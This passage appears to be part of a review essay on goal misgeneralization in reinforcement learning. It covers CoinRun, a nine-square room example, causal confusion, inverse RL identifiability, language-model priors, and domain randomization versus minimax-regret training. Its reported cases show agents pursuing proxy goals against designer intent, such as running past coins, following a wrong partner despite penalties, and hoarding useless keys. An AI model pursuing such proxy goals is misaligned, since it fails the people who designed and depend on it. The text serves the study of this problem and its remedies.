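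Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a non-distinguishing level by comparing only the best policies, so the training level is non-distinguishing for both "corner" and "homing". Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which reward functions share the same best policies. A second reward function R₂ has the same best policies as the first if there is a function Ψ of the state for which the expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) when a is one of the original best actions, and is smaller when it is not. Ψ(s) is then the best return available from s under R₂. For "homing" with γ = 0.9, Ψ is about 0.86 at the start, and 0.68, 0.48 and 0.25 when the agent is three, two and one steps from the corner. Any step that does not bring the agent closer to the corner gives a lower return.

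The distinction affects which remedy to choose. A learner that fitted an explicit model of the reward to its history, and then planned with that model, could discard "homing" and "move right" without new experience. It could also discard the goal of collecting shields in Shah and colleagues' experiment. But it would still have to guess between "coin" and "corner".

Langosco and colleagues found traces of both problems in a single program. Their algorithm, PPO, trains an *actor*, which chooses the actions, together with a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was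 highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the actor went straight through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The critic's estimates depended on a place that predicts reward perfectly in training, while the actor kept moving in a direction that would predict reward poorly but worked well as a policy.

### The effect of an action and the role of a feature

According to Schulte and Poupart's theorem, a learner that sees the direct causes of its own actions can learn what those actions do. Such a learner can still pick up false correlations. Deng and colleagues explain why, in reply to the idea that an agent learning from its own current behavior must be immune to them. The agent does learn P(r | s, do(a)), the chance of each reward r when it takes action a in state s. But a state contains many variables, and the effect of the action does not reveal which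 of them the reward depends on.

Their example is a system that recommends items to users. Some properties of an item affect whether users want it, and others only happen to accompany those properties. Suppose that in training, every item that users click on also has a clickbait headline. The system can find out exactly how often users click on each item it shows them, and still learn to recommend items for their headlines. If the headlines change later, it makes bad recommendations.

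The example depends on the pairing being perfect. If the catalog contains even one popular item with a plain headline, the system can recommend it and see whether people click. The system can then reach a separating transition, and the remedies for neglected experiences apply. If there is no such item, the system cannot create one, because it chooses items but does not write headlines. A later survey, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), presents a version of PPO that ignores spurious features "by construction". Its design separates the features, so the agent does not have to discover the separation by exploring.

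*Seeing is not Believing* formally models features that share a hidden cause. At each step, the environment draws a hidden variable c from a fixed distribution. The next value of every feature depends on the current state, the action and c. The policy sets the action independently of c, so acting intervenes on the action but not on the features, which remain correlated through c. The paper's main example is a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic in daylight and light traffic at night. Neither brightness nor traffic causes the other. Both depend on the sun and people's daily routines, which the car does not observe, and no way of driving can produce rush-hour traffic at midnight.

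One common way to make an agent robust is to train it for the worst case among all changes to the environment's transition probabilities within a set limit. *Seeing is not Believing* proves that when the distribution of the hidden cause can shift far enough, this method does worse in some environments than training for shifts in the hidden cause itself. Over T steps, each with a reward of at most 1, its worst-case total reward is at least T/8 lower, whatever the limit on changes to the transition probabilities.

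The paper also reports experiments on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. In each task, two features were correlated in training but not in the test. The scores below are averages of the published results across the tasks, where 1 is the score of the standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), in the training environment.

| Method | Average test score | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
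| Standard SAC | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.81 |
| Active sampling of uncertain transitions | 0.38 | 0.05 to 0.83 |
| Swapping feature values between states | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.04 |

The second method seeks out transitions that the learner is unsure about in order to reduce causal confusion. It did no better on average than the standard algorithm, as one would expect from the theorem if the missing combinations never occurred in training. But the experiments do not test that condition directly, and active sampling helped somewhat in one driving task, scoring 0.77 against 0.63.

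The third method, the paper's own, takes a state from the agent's experience and replaces one feature with its value from another state, preferably one that differs a lot in this feature and little in the others. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered steps. The agent can therefore practice driving through heavy traffic at night without having encountered it.

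This success does not contradict the theorem. If heavy traffic never occurred at night, no observed reward shows what driving in heavy traffic at night is worth, so the model's prediction has to depend on an assumption about the world. Training penalizes the model for every arrow in its causal graph, so it tends to leave out features that it does not need. This preference for fewer arrows is such an assumption, and it happened to suit these tasks. The method also assumes that features can be swapped independently, and the paper concedes that a swap sometimes breaks a real causal link. Altering between 20% and 70% of the data worked well, but performance collapsed above 80%.

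Swapping can only recombine values that occurred in training. The car had experienced night and heavy traffic separately, so swapping could combine them. In the nine-square room, the coin is in the same position in every state, so there is no other position to swap in.

### An observer has the same difficulty

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner watches somebody else act, without seeing any rewards, and tries to work out what reward function that person is pursuing. Researchers had long known that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. Amin and Singh (2016) separated two reasons for this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

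Amin and Singh call one kind of uncertainty about rewards *representational unidentifiability*. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, does not change which policies are best in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A constant reward function also falls into this category, since it makes all behavior equally good and so can explain any behavior. They regard this kind of uncertainty as unavoidable but mostly superficial.

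The other reason is *experimental unidentifiability*: the behavior fits two reward functions that would lead to different behavior in another environment. For example, suppose an agent in a grid with walls always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y is also somewhat rewarding and the agent passes through it whenever this does not make its path longer. An observer cannot tell which from this grid alone. When the walls change, the agent turns out to prefer y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. The observer can resolve the ambiguity by choosing more environments to watch the agent in.

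Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to this second kind. An agent can learn the wrong goal if the situations that distinguish it from the intended one arise only after training. The comparison is useful, but an observer has less evidence than a reinforcement learner. The observer sees only behavior, so "coin", "corner" and "homing" would all explain an agent that walks straight to the corner. A reinforcement learner also sees the rewards, which rule out "homing". Like the observer, though, it cannot distinguish goals that differ only in situations it has not met.

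Results from inverse reinforcement learning confirm that what can be learned about a reward function depends heavily on the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) starts from the fact that watching a person in a single task can never identify their reward function, because infinitely many others would produce the same policy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which watching several experts in different environments is enough to identify the reward function. It also includes a negative result for environments with exogenous variables, which change independently of the agent's actions. The coin's position in CoinRun is such a variable.

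### What an almost obvious theorem rules out

An active learner's choices affect what it observes, but the proof shows that they can help separate two hypotheses only by leading to transitions for which the hypotheses predict different rewards. If the agent cannot reach any such transition, a curiosity bonus, a larger network, a longer memory and experiments designed to refute its own model will all fail, because both hypotheses predict the same observations. Policy confounding is different, because other paths through the same environment do separate the features.

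Before training an agent, designers can also use the theorem to list the goals they are worried about and, for each one, look for a reachable step where its reward differs from that of the intended goal. In the room, they only need to look at the generator. In a large environment, the search may be difficult, and it covers only the goals somebody has thought of.

In practice, how often an agent can reach a separating transition matters as well as whether it can reach one at all. Suppose a fault in the generator puts the coin outside the corner in one level out of 10,000. A separating transition is then reachable, and the converse applies. But even a perfect explorer has to wait 10,000 episodes on average for the first such level, because its choices don't affect μ. In Volodin and colleagues' corridor, by contrast, the right policy reaches the informative place in every episode.

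The product of factors shows where further evidence could come from. Someone can change μ so that the coin starts in different places, or change p, for example by letting the episode continue after the agent touches the coin. The learner can also receive information from outside its history of play, such as an answer from a supervisor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly rely on one of these sources. Their method assumes that training can include levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and they note that other assumptions may be necessary if no accessible level does so.

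This does not determine which goal an agent will pursue when its training fits more than one. Skalse and colleagues observe that if the states an agent can reach in use are very different from those it could reach in training, a learned reward function will depend mostly on the algorithm's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization unavoidable in their version of CoinRun if this bias does not match what the designers intended. The match can be partial. They estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run past it when it was placed randomly. Agents that had only ever found the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this estimate.

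## The case that the learner's prior knowledge settles the question

Training in the nine-square room doesn't change a learner's odds between "coin" and "corner", so a learner that starts at 99 to 1 in favor of "coin" stays at 99 to 1. When someone moves the coin, this learner goes after it. Training didn't help it choose between the two, but it didn't need that help because its starting odds already favored the right one.

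The third view is that a learner's prior knowledge settles such questions in practice. When two goals fit the training data equally well, the learner's choice between them depends on what it had before training, including the structure of its network and anything it learned from earlier data. A learner that already favors the goal the designer intended needs no further evidence. This view is compatible with the earlier proof, which does not specify the learner's starting odds for each goal.

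One objection is that the same network cannot reliably satisfy both the laboratory that rewards the coin and the one that rewards the corner. A defender of the view can answer that such laboratories are not equally common. If 95 of every 100 designers who put a coin at the end of a level want the agent to get the coin, a learner that always assumes the coin is the goal does what its designer wants in 95 cases. People collect coins, especially in video games, so someone who watched a few rounds of CoinRun would probably guess the goal. Experiments are needed to find out whether a machine would guess the same way.

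### What a learner can pick up from reading

The agents in CoinRun start with random weights, so they have no prior knowledge of coins. A language model would bring more knowledge to the same task, because developers train it to predict huge amounts of human writing, much of which explains why things happen. To predict such text well, a model has to learn particular facts about causes, and probably also general principles, such as that two things can occur together because a third causes both. People also get most of their scientific knowledge from other people's explanations, since few have run a controlled experiment. If a coin always lay in the same corner, a model with this background might recognize that either the coin or the corner could be the source of the reward.

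A skeptic can reply that a model may repeat what people write about causes without using it when it acts. Even a model that does use it may have learned only that the coin and the corner are confounded, which is a reason to doubt both explanations but does not show which one is correct.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a learner can learn to experiment from records of someone else's experiments. In each episode, a new causal graph linked five variables, A to E. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed what changed, and used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The learner only copied the expert's recorded actions. D never affected E in any of the records, even indirectly.

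Lampinen and colleagues then let the trained agent act on its own in graphs where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It carried out the experiments, used the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. A follow-up test showed that the agent had to intervene, since observing the variables was not enough. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen in training.

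A second game is closer to ordinary perception. Objects differ in color, shape and texture, and in each episode the player earns a reward for picking up an object that is unique in one of these dimensions, without being told which. The player has a magic wand that changes one feature of an object, so it can make an object unique in shape alone and pick it up to find out whether shape determines the reward. After three such trials, the player loses the wand and has to choose among objects that are each unique in a different dimension.

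Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, was tested on a text version of this game. Its prompt contained four sample episodes in which only two of the three dimensions ever mattered, followed by an episode in which the third did. It could apply the strategy to the third dimension only when the samples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues had also selected sample episodes that worked well.

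These results are good evidence that a learner can carry over a method of investigation from passive training. But every agent tested could separate the features when it needed to, either by setting any variable it liked or by using the wand. Knowing how to experiment does not help an agent in the nine-square room unless it has a wand that moves the coin.

### Explanations that name the right feature

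In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues removed the wand. In training, the rewarded object was unique in color, shape and texture at once, so the rewards and the expert's actions were consistent with a rule based on any of the three. The agents learned to copy the expert and to predict short English explanations, which were about shape for some agents and about color or texture for others. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The agents tended to choose the object that was unique in the dimension their explanations had described. Earlier work had found the same result in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

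This is the only experiment in the group in which learners resolved a perfect correlation as the researchers wanted, and they did so almost perfectly. Yet the three groups of agents had identical designs, so the explanations were enough to override any preference in that design, in whichever direction the researchers chose. The explanations therefore worked as extra data. In the terms of the earlier proof, they add a factor that differs between "shape" and "texture".

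A defender of prior knowledge can still claim part of this result. A language model is trained on many explanations before it is given any particular task, and some of them may bear on the task. An explanation of how video games work would favor "coin" over "corner" even if its writer had never heard of CoinRun. But it helps only if it is a good guide to what this designer wants.

### Goals stated in words

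Designers can also tell an agent its goal directly. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that this helps with goal misgeneralization. Language agents call a language model repeatedly to plan and act, and store their goals as text that people can read. The instruction "get the coin" would settle the question in the nine-square room for any agent that understood and followed it.

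The instruction "finish the level" would not separate features that always come with reward. PromptRiskDB, a catalog of AI risks, includes the objection that natural language also leaves goals underspecified. Users often do not spell out everything they want, especially which parts of the environment should stay as they are.

A language model can follow the pattern in its examples even when it conflicts with a clear instruction. Shah and colleagues found this with Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They asked it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 in a dialogue with a user who could supply the variables' values. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknown variables. At least three rules fitted these samples equally well: ask for each unknown value, ask exactly two questions, or ask at least one question before answering. The prompt also included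 an instruction to give the result once the model knew the values of all the variables.

Shah and colleagues then tried expressions with other numbers of unknowns. With one or three, Gopher asked the right number of questions, so it had not learned to ask exactly two. With none, it asked needless questions, such as what the value of 6 was. Its prior knowledge and the instruction had removed one of the unintended rules but not the other, although the instruction contradicted both. Gopher dates from 2021. Current models are far more capable and may well avoid this mistake, but the experiment still shows that the same model, with the same prompt, can resolve one ambiguity as its designers intended and another in a way they did not.

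### Which feature trained agents have followed

Agents with no prior training on text also prefer some features to others. Researchers find these preferences by training an agent where two features always appear together, then testing it where they appear separately. Langosco and colleagues did this in several games in which the agent learns from images of the screen.

In CoinRun, neither the actor nor the critic of a single agent favored the coin. The actor ran on through the end wall, while the critic valued the place in front of it. The researchers also calculated which parts of the image most affected the critic's estimate, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. They concluded that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases.

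In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The walls changed from level to level, but in training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The mouse still relied on location even when the cheese's position had varied a little within that corner during training.

Both games tested whether the agent would follow an object's appearance or its location, and the agent favored location. In a third game, location was no longer a clue, because the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random positions in the maze. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar color and the familiar shape. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the only way to the gem led across the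 line.

No choice in that test is a mistake in itself, because the designers could have meant either "yellow things" or "lines". If they meant lines, the agent had the wrong goal. The training reward was correct under both readings.

Sometimes an agent acts on a preference even when the rewards favor different behavior. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

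### Where the preference for yellow came from

The yellow gem might suggest that these networks rely more on color than on shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to test this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that the original test made lines harder to see than gems. The software shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different yellows.

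Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed these differences in a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares, where training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the levels it trains on, and tested them all on the same 1,000 levels. An agent on its way to one object accidentally steps on the other about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

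Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had learned only to look for yellow, the color of the line should not have mattered.

The explanation begins with how computers store images. Each pixel has three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Against a black background, the objects look like this in the three channels:

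| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent that finds its goal using only the green channel cannot see the red line, so it goes to the gem. One that uses only the red channel cannot see the green line. Both do equally well in training, where the goal appears in both channels.

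To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. If the explanation is right, agents that preferred the green line to the red line should also prefer the gem to the red line. They tended to do so, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, though the researchers had expected a closer match. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem, so shape may have mattered to it.

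The designers of the original test considered two features, yellow and line-shaped. Because yellow consisted of two separate signals, the network received at least three features that always appeared together, and the rewards did not favor any of them. A designer who hopes an agent will prefer the right feature has to consider features that people would not think of as separate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn much about shape, and they expect agents with more complex vision could have a real preference between color and shape.

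### Different runs and different preferences

If all agents with the same design resolved a tie the same way, designers could find out the preference once and plan around it. This seems possible in some cases. Langosco and colleagues report that behavior in each of their games was consistent across several random seeds.

The simpler maze gave a less reassuring result, since changing the seed could change which color channel an agent relied on. Shah and colleagues also list random effects, such as a network's initial weights, among the factors that determine which solution training produces when several fit. To look for rare cases, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and then offered each agent 11 different pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still finding its way around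 the maze well. Another did worse than random play when both objects were lines in a single pure color. All 512 agents were trained with the same procedure, so these two differed from the others only by chance.

A single agent can be inconsistent too. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger used a simple environment where they could tell the agent some of its goals explicitly but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain why an agent chose one over another. They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues at a given moment. If that is right, an agent could go for the coin in a dozen test levels and for the corner in the next one.

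### An agent that follows a bad guide

In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the agent could observe that it was pursuing the wrong goal. It had to visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world with obstacles, in an order that changed every episode and that it did not know at the start. It received a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner instead of finding the order by trial and error.

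"Visit the spheres in the correct order" and "follow the partner" led to the same behavior in these episodes. For the test, the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere and received one negative reward after another. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a total of 0 or 1.

The agent observes its past rewards, so it could have noticed the first negative reward, left its partner and searched for the correct order. But this informative reward had no effect on its behavior, presumably because following the expert had not given it practice in responding to such rewards. The nine-square room is different because training there never produces an informative reward.

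Lampinen and colleagues' agents changed their behavior in response to what they found, and the expert they copied had experimented in every episode. This gives some support to the case for prior knowledge, because a learner with a habit of checking its assumptions could recover from a wrong preference soon after the features stop appearing together. But the habit has to come from earlier training, and it helps only after the agent has made at least one mistake.

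### Pigeons with the same problem

Psychologists studied the same ambiguity in animals long before there were programs like these. *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años* (Vila and Monroy, 2015) describes an experiment that George Reynolds published in 1961. Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck at a lit key. When the key showed a white triangle on a red background, pecking brought a reward at irregular intervals, three minutes apart on average. When it showed a white circle on green, pecking brought nothing. The triangle and the red always appeared together, so the birds could not tell from their rewards which of the two mattered.

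After six training sessions, Reynolds showed the birds each part separately and gave no rewards. One bird pecked more at the triangle and the other more at red. Both pecked little at the circle or at green. The two birds had the same training, and nothing in the experiment explains the difference.

Two birds are too few to show how common each preference is, and later studies disagree with Reynolds. Farthing and Hearst (1970) found that color controlled pecking more easily than shape did, and Kendall and Mills (1979) also observed more pecking at color. Wilkie and Mason (1976) questioned the method. They trained pigeons on a combination of shape and color, then measured how quickly the birds learned to tell the patterns apart by one part alone. By this measure, both parts could control the birds' behavior. A bird that does not peck at a triangle may still have learned something about triangles.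 Likewise, the artificial agents' choices show which feature guides them but may not show everything they have learned.

Vila and Monroy ran their own version with four university students, who had to click on a hidden spot on a computer screen to escape a collapsing Maya temple. The spot lay in the right angle of a triangle, next to a purple symbol. When the researchers tested the two clues separately, all four students relied more on the symbol than on the geometry. In a second experiment, they varied the color of the symbols, and geometry became the stronger clue. Even with their prior knowledge, people seem to have followed whichever clue was easier to use in that version of the task.

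### Why the simpler goal tends to win

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features or because it gives the agent a target more often, as keys do compared with chests. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things, such as food and love.

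The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that training might favor simple goals because they fix fewer of a network's weights, so more settings of the weights produce them. Suppose a network has three weights, each between 0 and 1. If a goal requires one weight to lie in a particular range of width 0.01, 1 in 100 settings produces it. For a goal that requires two weights to lie in such ranges, only 1 in 10,000 does. If training were equally likely to end at any successful setting, it would find the first goal about a hundred times as often. The post presents the idea as a guess and reports no experiments. One reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more, because an agent that discovers early that running right earns nearly all the reward has little left to gain from learning about the coin.

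Both explanations predict trouble in the nine-square room. The agent and the coin can occupy different squares in 9 × 8 = 72 ways, and training covers the eight in which the coin is at the top right. A policy for "corner" can ignore the coin and apply the same eight choices to all the other combinations. A policy for "coin" must also take account of the coin's position, which never varied in training. The simplest way to extend the trained behavior is therefore wrong if the designer wants the agent to reach the coin.

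But what counts as simple depends on the learner. For the agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, a single color channel was simpler than "yellow". For a model that has learned from millions of pages about games, "get the coin" may be simpler than "go to the square where the coin has been so far". This is the best reason to expect learners' preferences to improve as they bring more knowledge. The third view is therefore a forecast about particular learners. Gopher's needless questions show that such a forecast can be right about one ambiguity and wrong about another.

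An agent's preferences do break ties between features, but in most of these experiments agents without useful prior knowledge favored something the designer did not want. Rewards in training do not reveal these preferences, so a designer who wants to rely on them needs test levels in which the features appear separately. A new seed can change the outcome, so the designer has to test the particular agent that people will use. A designer who can build such levels can also add them to the training environment.

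## The case for varying the training environment

The designers of the nine-square room can separate the coin from the corner, which the agent cannot do by exploring. If they make the generator put the coin on a random square, the coin will be outside the corner in most episodes, and the rewards will soon show which of the two matters. The fourth view is that designers should vary the environment like this whenever several features always come with reward, so that the agent also trains where those features occur separately.

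A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training in an environment that fits two goals equally well may produce goal misgeneralization, but it does not show how much variation in the environment would prevent this.

Besides an object's position, designers can vary the length of training episodes and the agent's partners. When Shah and colleagues lengthened the training episodes of their shield-collecting agent from 25 steps to 100, the agent experienced periods without monsters, and it then behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on 200-step episodes. For the agent that followed its partner from sphere to sphere, the developers suggested training with a wider range of partners.

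### How much variation was enough

Langosco and colleagues tested the remedy on CoinRun. They trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of the levels had one, the agents ran past the coin to the end much less often, and larger shares reduced this behavior further.

Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position across all levels, but only slightly. They chose a random horizontal position in the last 20% of the level and dropped the coin there until it landed on something solid. Agents trained this way also reached coins in the rest of the level, where they had never found one in training. The result is an average over ten random seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each trained agent. Designers therefore do not always have to cover every position the agent will encounter later.

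The mouse in the corner maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but it kept using location as a clue until the region was quite large. This is possibly because a mouse that goes to the corner first loses little when the cheese is always nearby, whereas an agent that runs past a coin to the end wall may lose the whole reward. Neither team tested this explanation.

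### Why rare levels can have too little effect

Suppose the coin lies outside the corner in a fraction α of episodes in the nine-square room. A policy that always seeks the corner, and never touches a coin lying elsewhere on its way, still gets the coin in the remaining 1 − α of episodes. With α = 0.02, it succeeds in 98% of episodes, while a policy that seeks the coin succeeds in all of them.

The difference is just as small with discounting. If γ = 0.9 and the coin is at the bottom right in the unusual episodes, the coin-seeking policy has an average return of about 0.732 and the corner-seeking policy about 0.714. A policy that always seeks the coin would lose the same 0.018 by making a two-move detour in 13% of the ordinary episodes. Training that stops a little short of the best possible return could leave either fault in place.

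At α = 0.02, an agent that explores will probably encounter a separating transition within a hundred episodes, so a lack of data is not the problem. But the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average return, and rare episodes have little effect on it.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the same problem in a car that learns to imitate human drivers. If one model predicts human driving on wide roads slightly better than another but is worse at avoiding rare hazards, it can have the better average score and still be far more dangerous. The paper proposes dividing the intended behavior into many requirements, each with its own test situations, measure of loss and threshold for an acceptable loss. The aim is to violate as few requirements as possible. In the nine-square room, "get the coin when it is in the corner" and "get the coin when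 it is elsewhere" could be separate requirements. A perfect record with coins in the corner would then not make up for missing coins elsewhere, however rare those were.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about rare levels in *domain randomization*, the standard way of training on varied levels, in which a generator draws every level from a fixed distribution and the algorithm tries to maximize the average return. They call a level *C-distinguishing* if at least one of the best policies for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. With the coin at the bottom right of the nine-square room, the best return is 0.9, and a policy that walks to the corner while avoiding the coin gets 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9.

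Suppose a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and this share rises to β in deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, training might find a policy that, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy but falls more than βC short of the best return for the intended goal.

The proof constructs this policy by following a best policy for the proxy in every level and, in the distinguishing levels, choosing one that does badly on the intended goal. The policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, since a best policy for the proxy is also a best policy for the intended goal there. It loses at most 1 in the distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. In the room,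 a policy that loses 0.018 in training would lose 0.9 if the coin were always at the bottom right in deployment.

Theorem 1 shows that training can end with such a policy, but not how likely this is. The outcome also depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the theorem does not model. The theorem is therefore consistent with the success of Langosco and colleagues at α = 0.02.

### Replacing the average with the worst case

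Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the best return that any policy could achieve in a level θ and the return that the agent's policy achieves there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

For a distribution of levels, the expected regret is the average of these differences. *Minimax expected regret* means choosing the policy whose expected regret is smallest under the distribution that is worst for it, which is the one an adversary would pick after seeing the policy. In the room with two possible coin positions, the corner-seeking policy has a regret of 0 when the coin is in the corner and 0.9 when it is at the bottom right. An adversary would always put the coin at the bottom right. This raises the policy's expected regret from 0.018 to 0.9 and gives training a strong signal to change the policy.

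According to Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case expected regret is within ε of the minimum also has an average return within ε of the best in deployment, whatever the shares α and β. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in every level, which makes the minimum worst-case regret zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy whose return is within ε of the best under every possible distribution has a worst-case expected regret within ε of the minimum. If the adversary's choice is only within η of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

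The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose. A level with the coin outside the corner may have zero probability in ordinary training, but it must be in the set of possible levels.

The proof also fails if the agent cannot see everything that matters about the level. Suppose some levels hide a coin behind one of two doors and leave time to open only one. The agent can do no better than guess, so in the worst case its expected regret is at least 0.5. Reducing regret below 0.5 in the other levels then does not improve the minimax objective, and a policy that misses half the coins in plain sight would still satisfy the criterion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues include this loss in a weaker version of the theorem, and note that a refinement of the criterion could avoid it.

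### How the adversary finds informative levels

In *unsupervised environment design*, a program chooses training levels while the agent learns. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case where the program gives every level the same score and so picks at random. Regret-based methods give higher scores to levels where the agent's regret is higher.

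Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods. One, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), stores 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. In other rounds, the agent trains on stored levels. Suppose that 1% of new levels have the cheese outside the corner and the mouse always runs to the corner. A batch of 256 new levels contains two or three of these. They stay in the store because the mouse does badly in them, while levels it solves well drop out, so the mouse trains on the unusual levels much more often than the generator produces them.

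ACCEL, the second method, also makes small random edits to levels from the store and keeps the edited versions that have high regret. It can therefore make many variants of one useful level. In the main experiments, the edits could add or remove walls or move the mouse's starting point, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the exact maximum by solving each maze with an algorithm, which is possible only because the mazes are simple.

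Regret is a better criterion than return for an adversary choosing training levels. An adversary that picked the levels with the lowest returns would soon choose mazes where walls block the way to the cheese. Regret in such a maze is zero, because no policy could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the return-based adversary in the corner maze and found that, for most training distributions, about 80% of the levels in the store were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels that the generator produced. The agents received so little reward that they did not learn to solve even ordinary mazes.

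### Results in three mazes

The experiments used mazes on a 13 × 13 grid. In one, the mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and stepping onto a dish without cheese ended the episode with no reward. The third was a version of Langosco and colleagues' maze with keys and chests. Most of its training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing ones had 10 keys and 3 chests.

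Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and added 0% and 100% for comparison. They trained all the agents with PPO, for 200 million steps in the two cheese mazes and 400 million in the environment with keys and chests. They then tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

| Maze | Share that domain randomization needed | Result with regret-based methods |
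|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Most did well at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL did well at lower shares with exact regret, but worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

With exact regret, ACCEL did well in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, even when the generator produced only one in 100,000. Agents that failed the test were still competent. They solved ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

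The results also show that the share of training environments that must be varied depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues had succeeded with 2% in CoinRun, but domain randomization needed about 10% in the corner maze.

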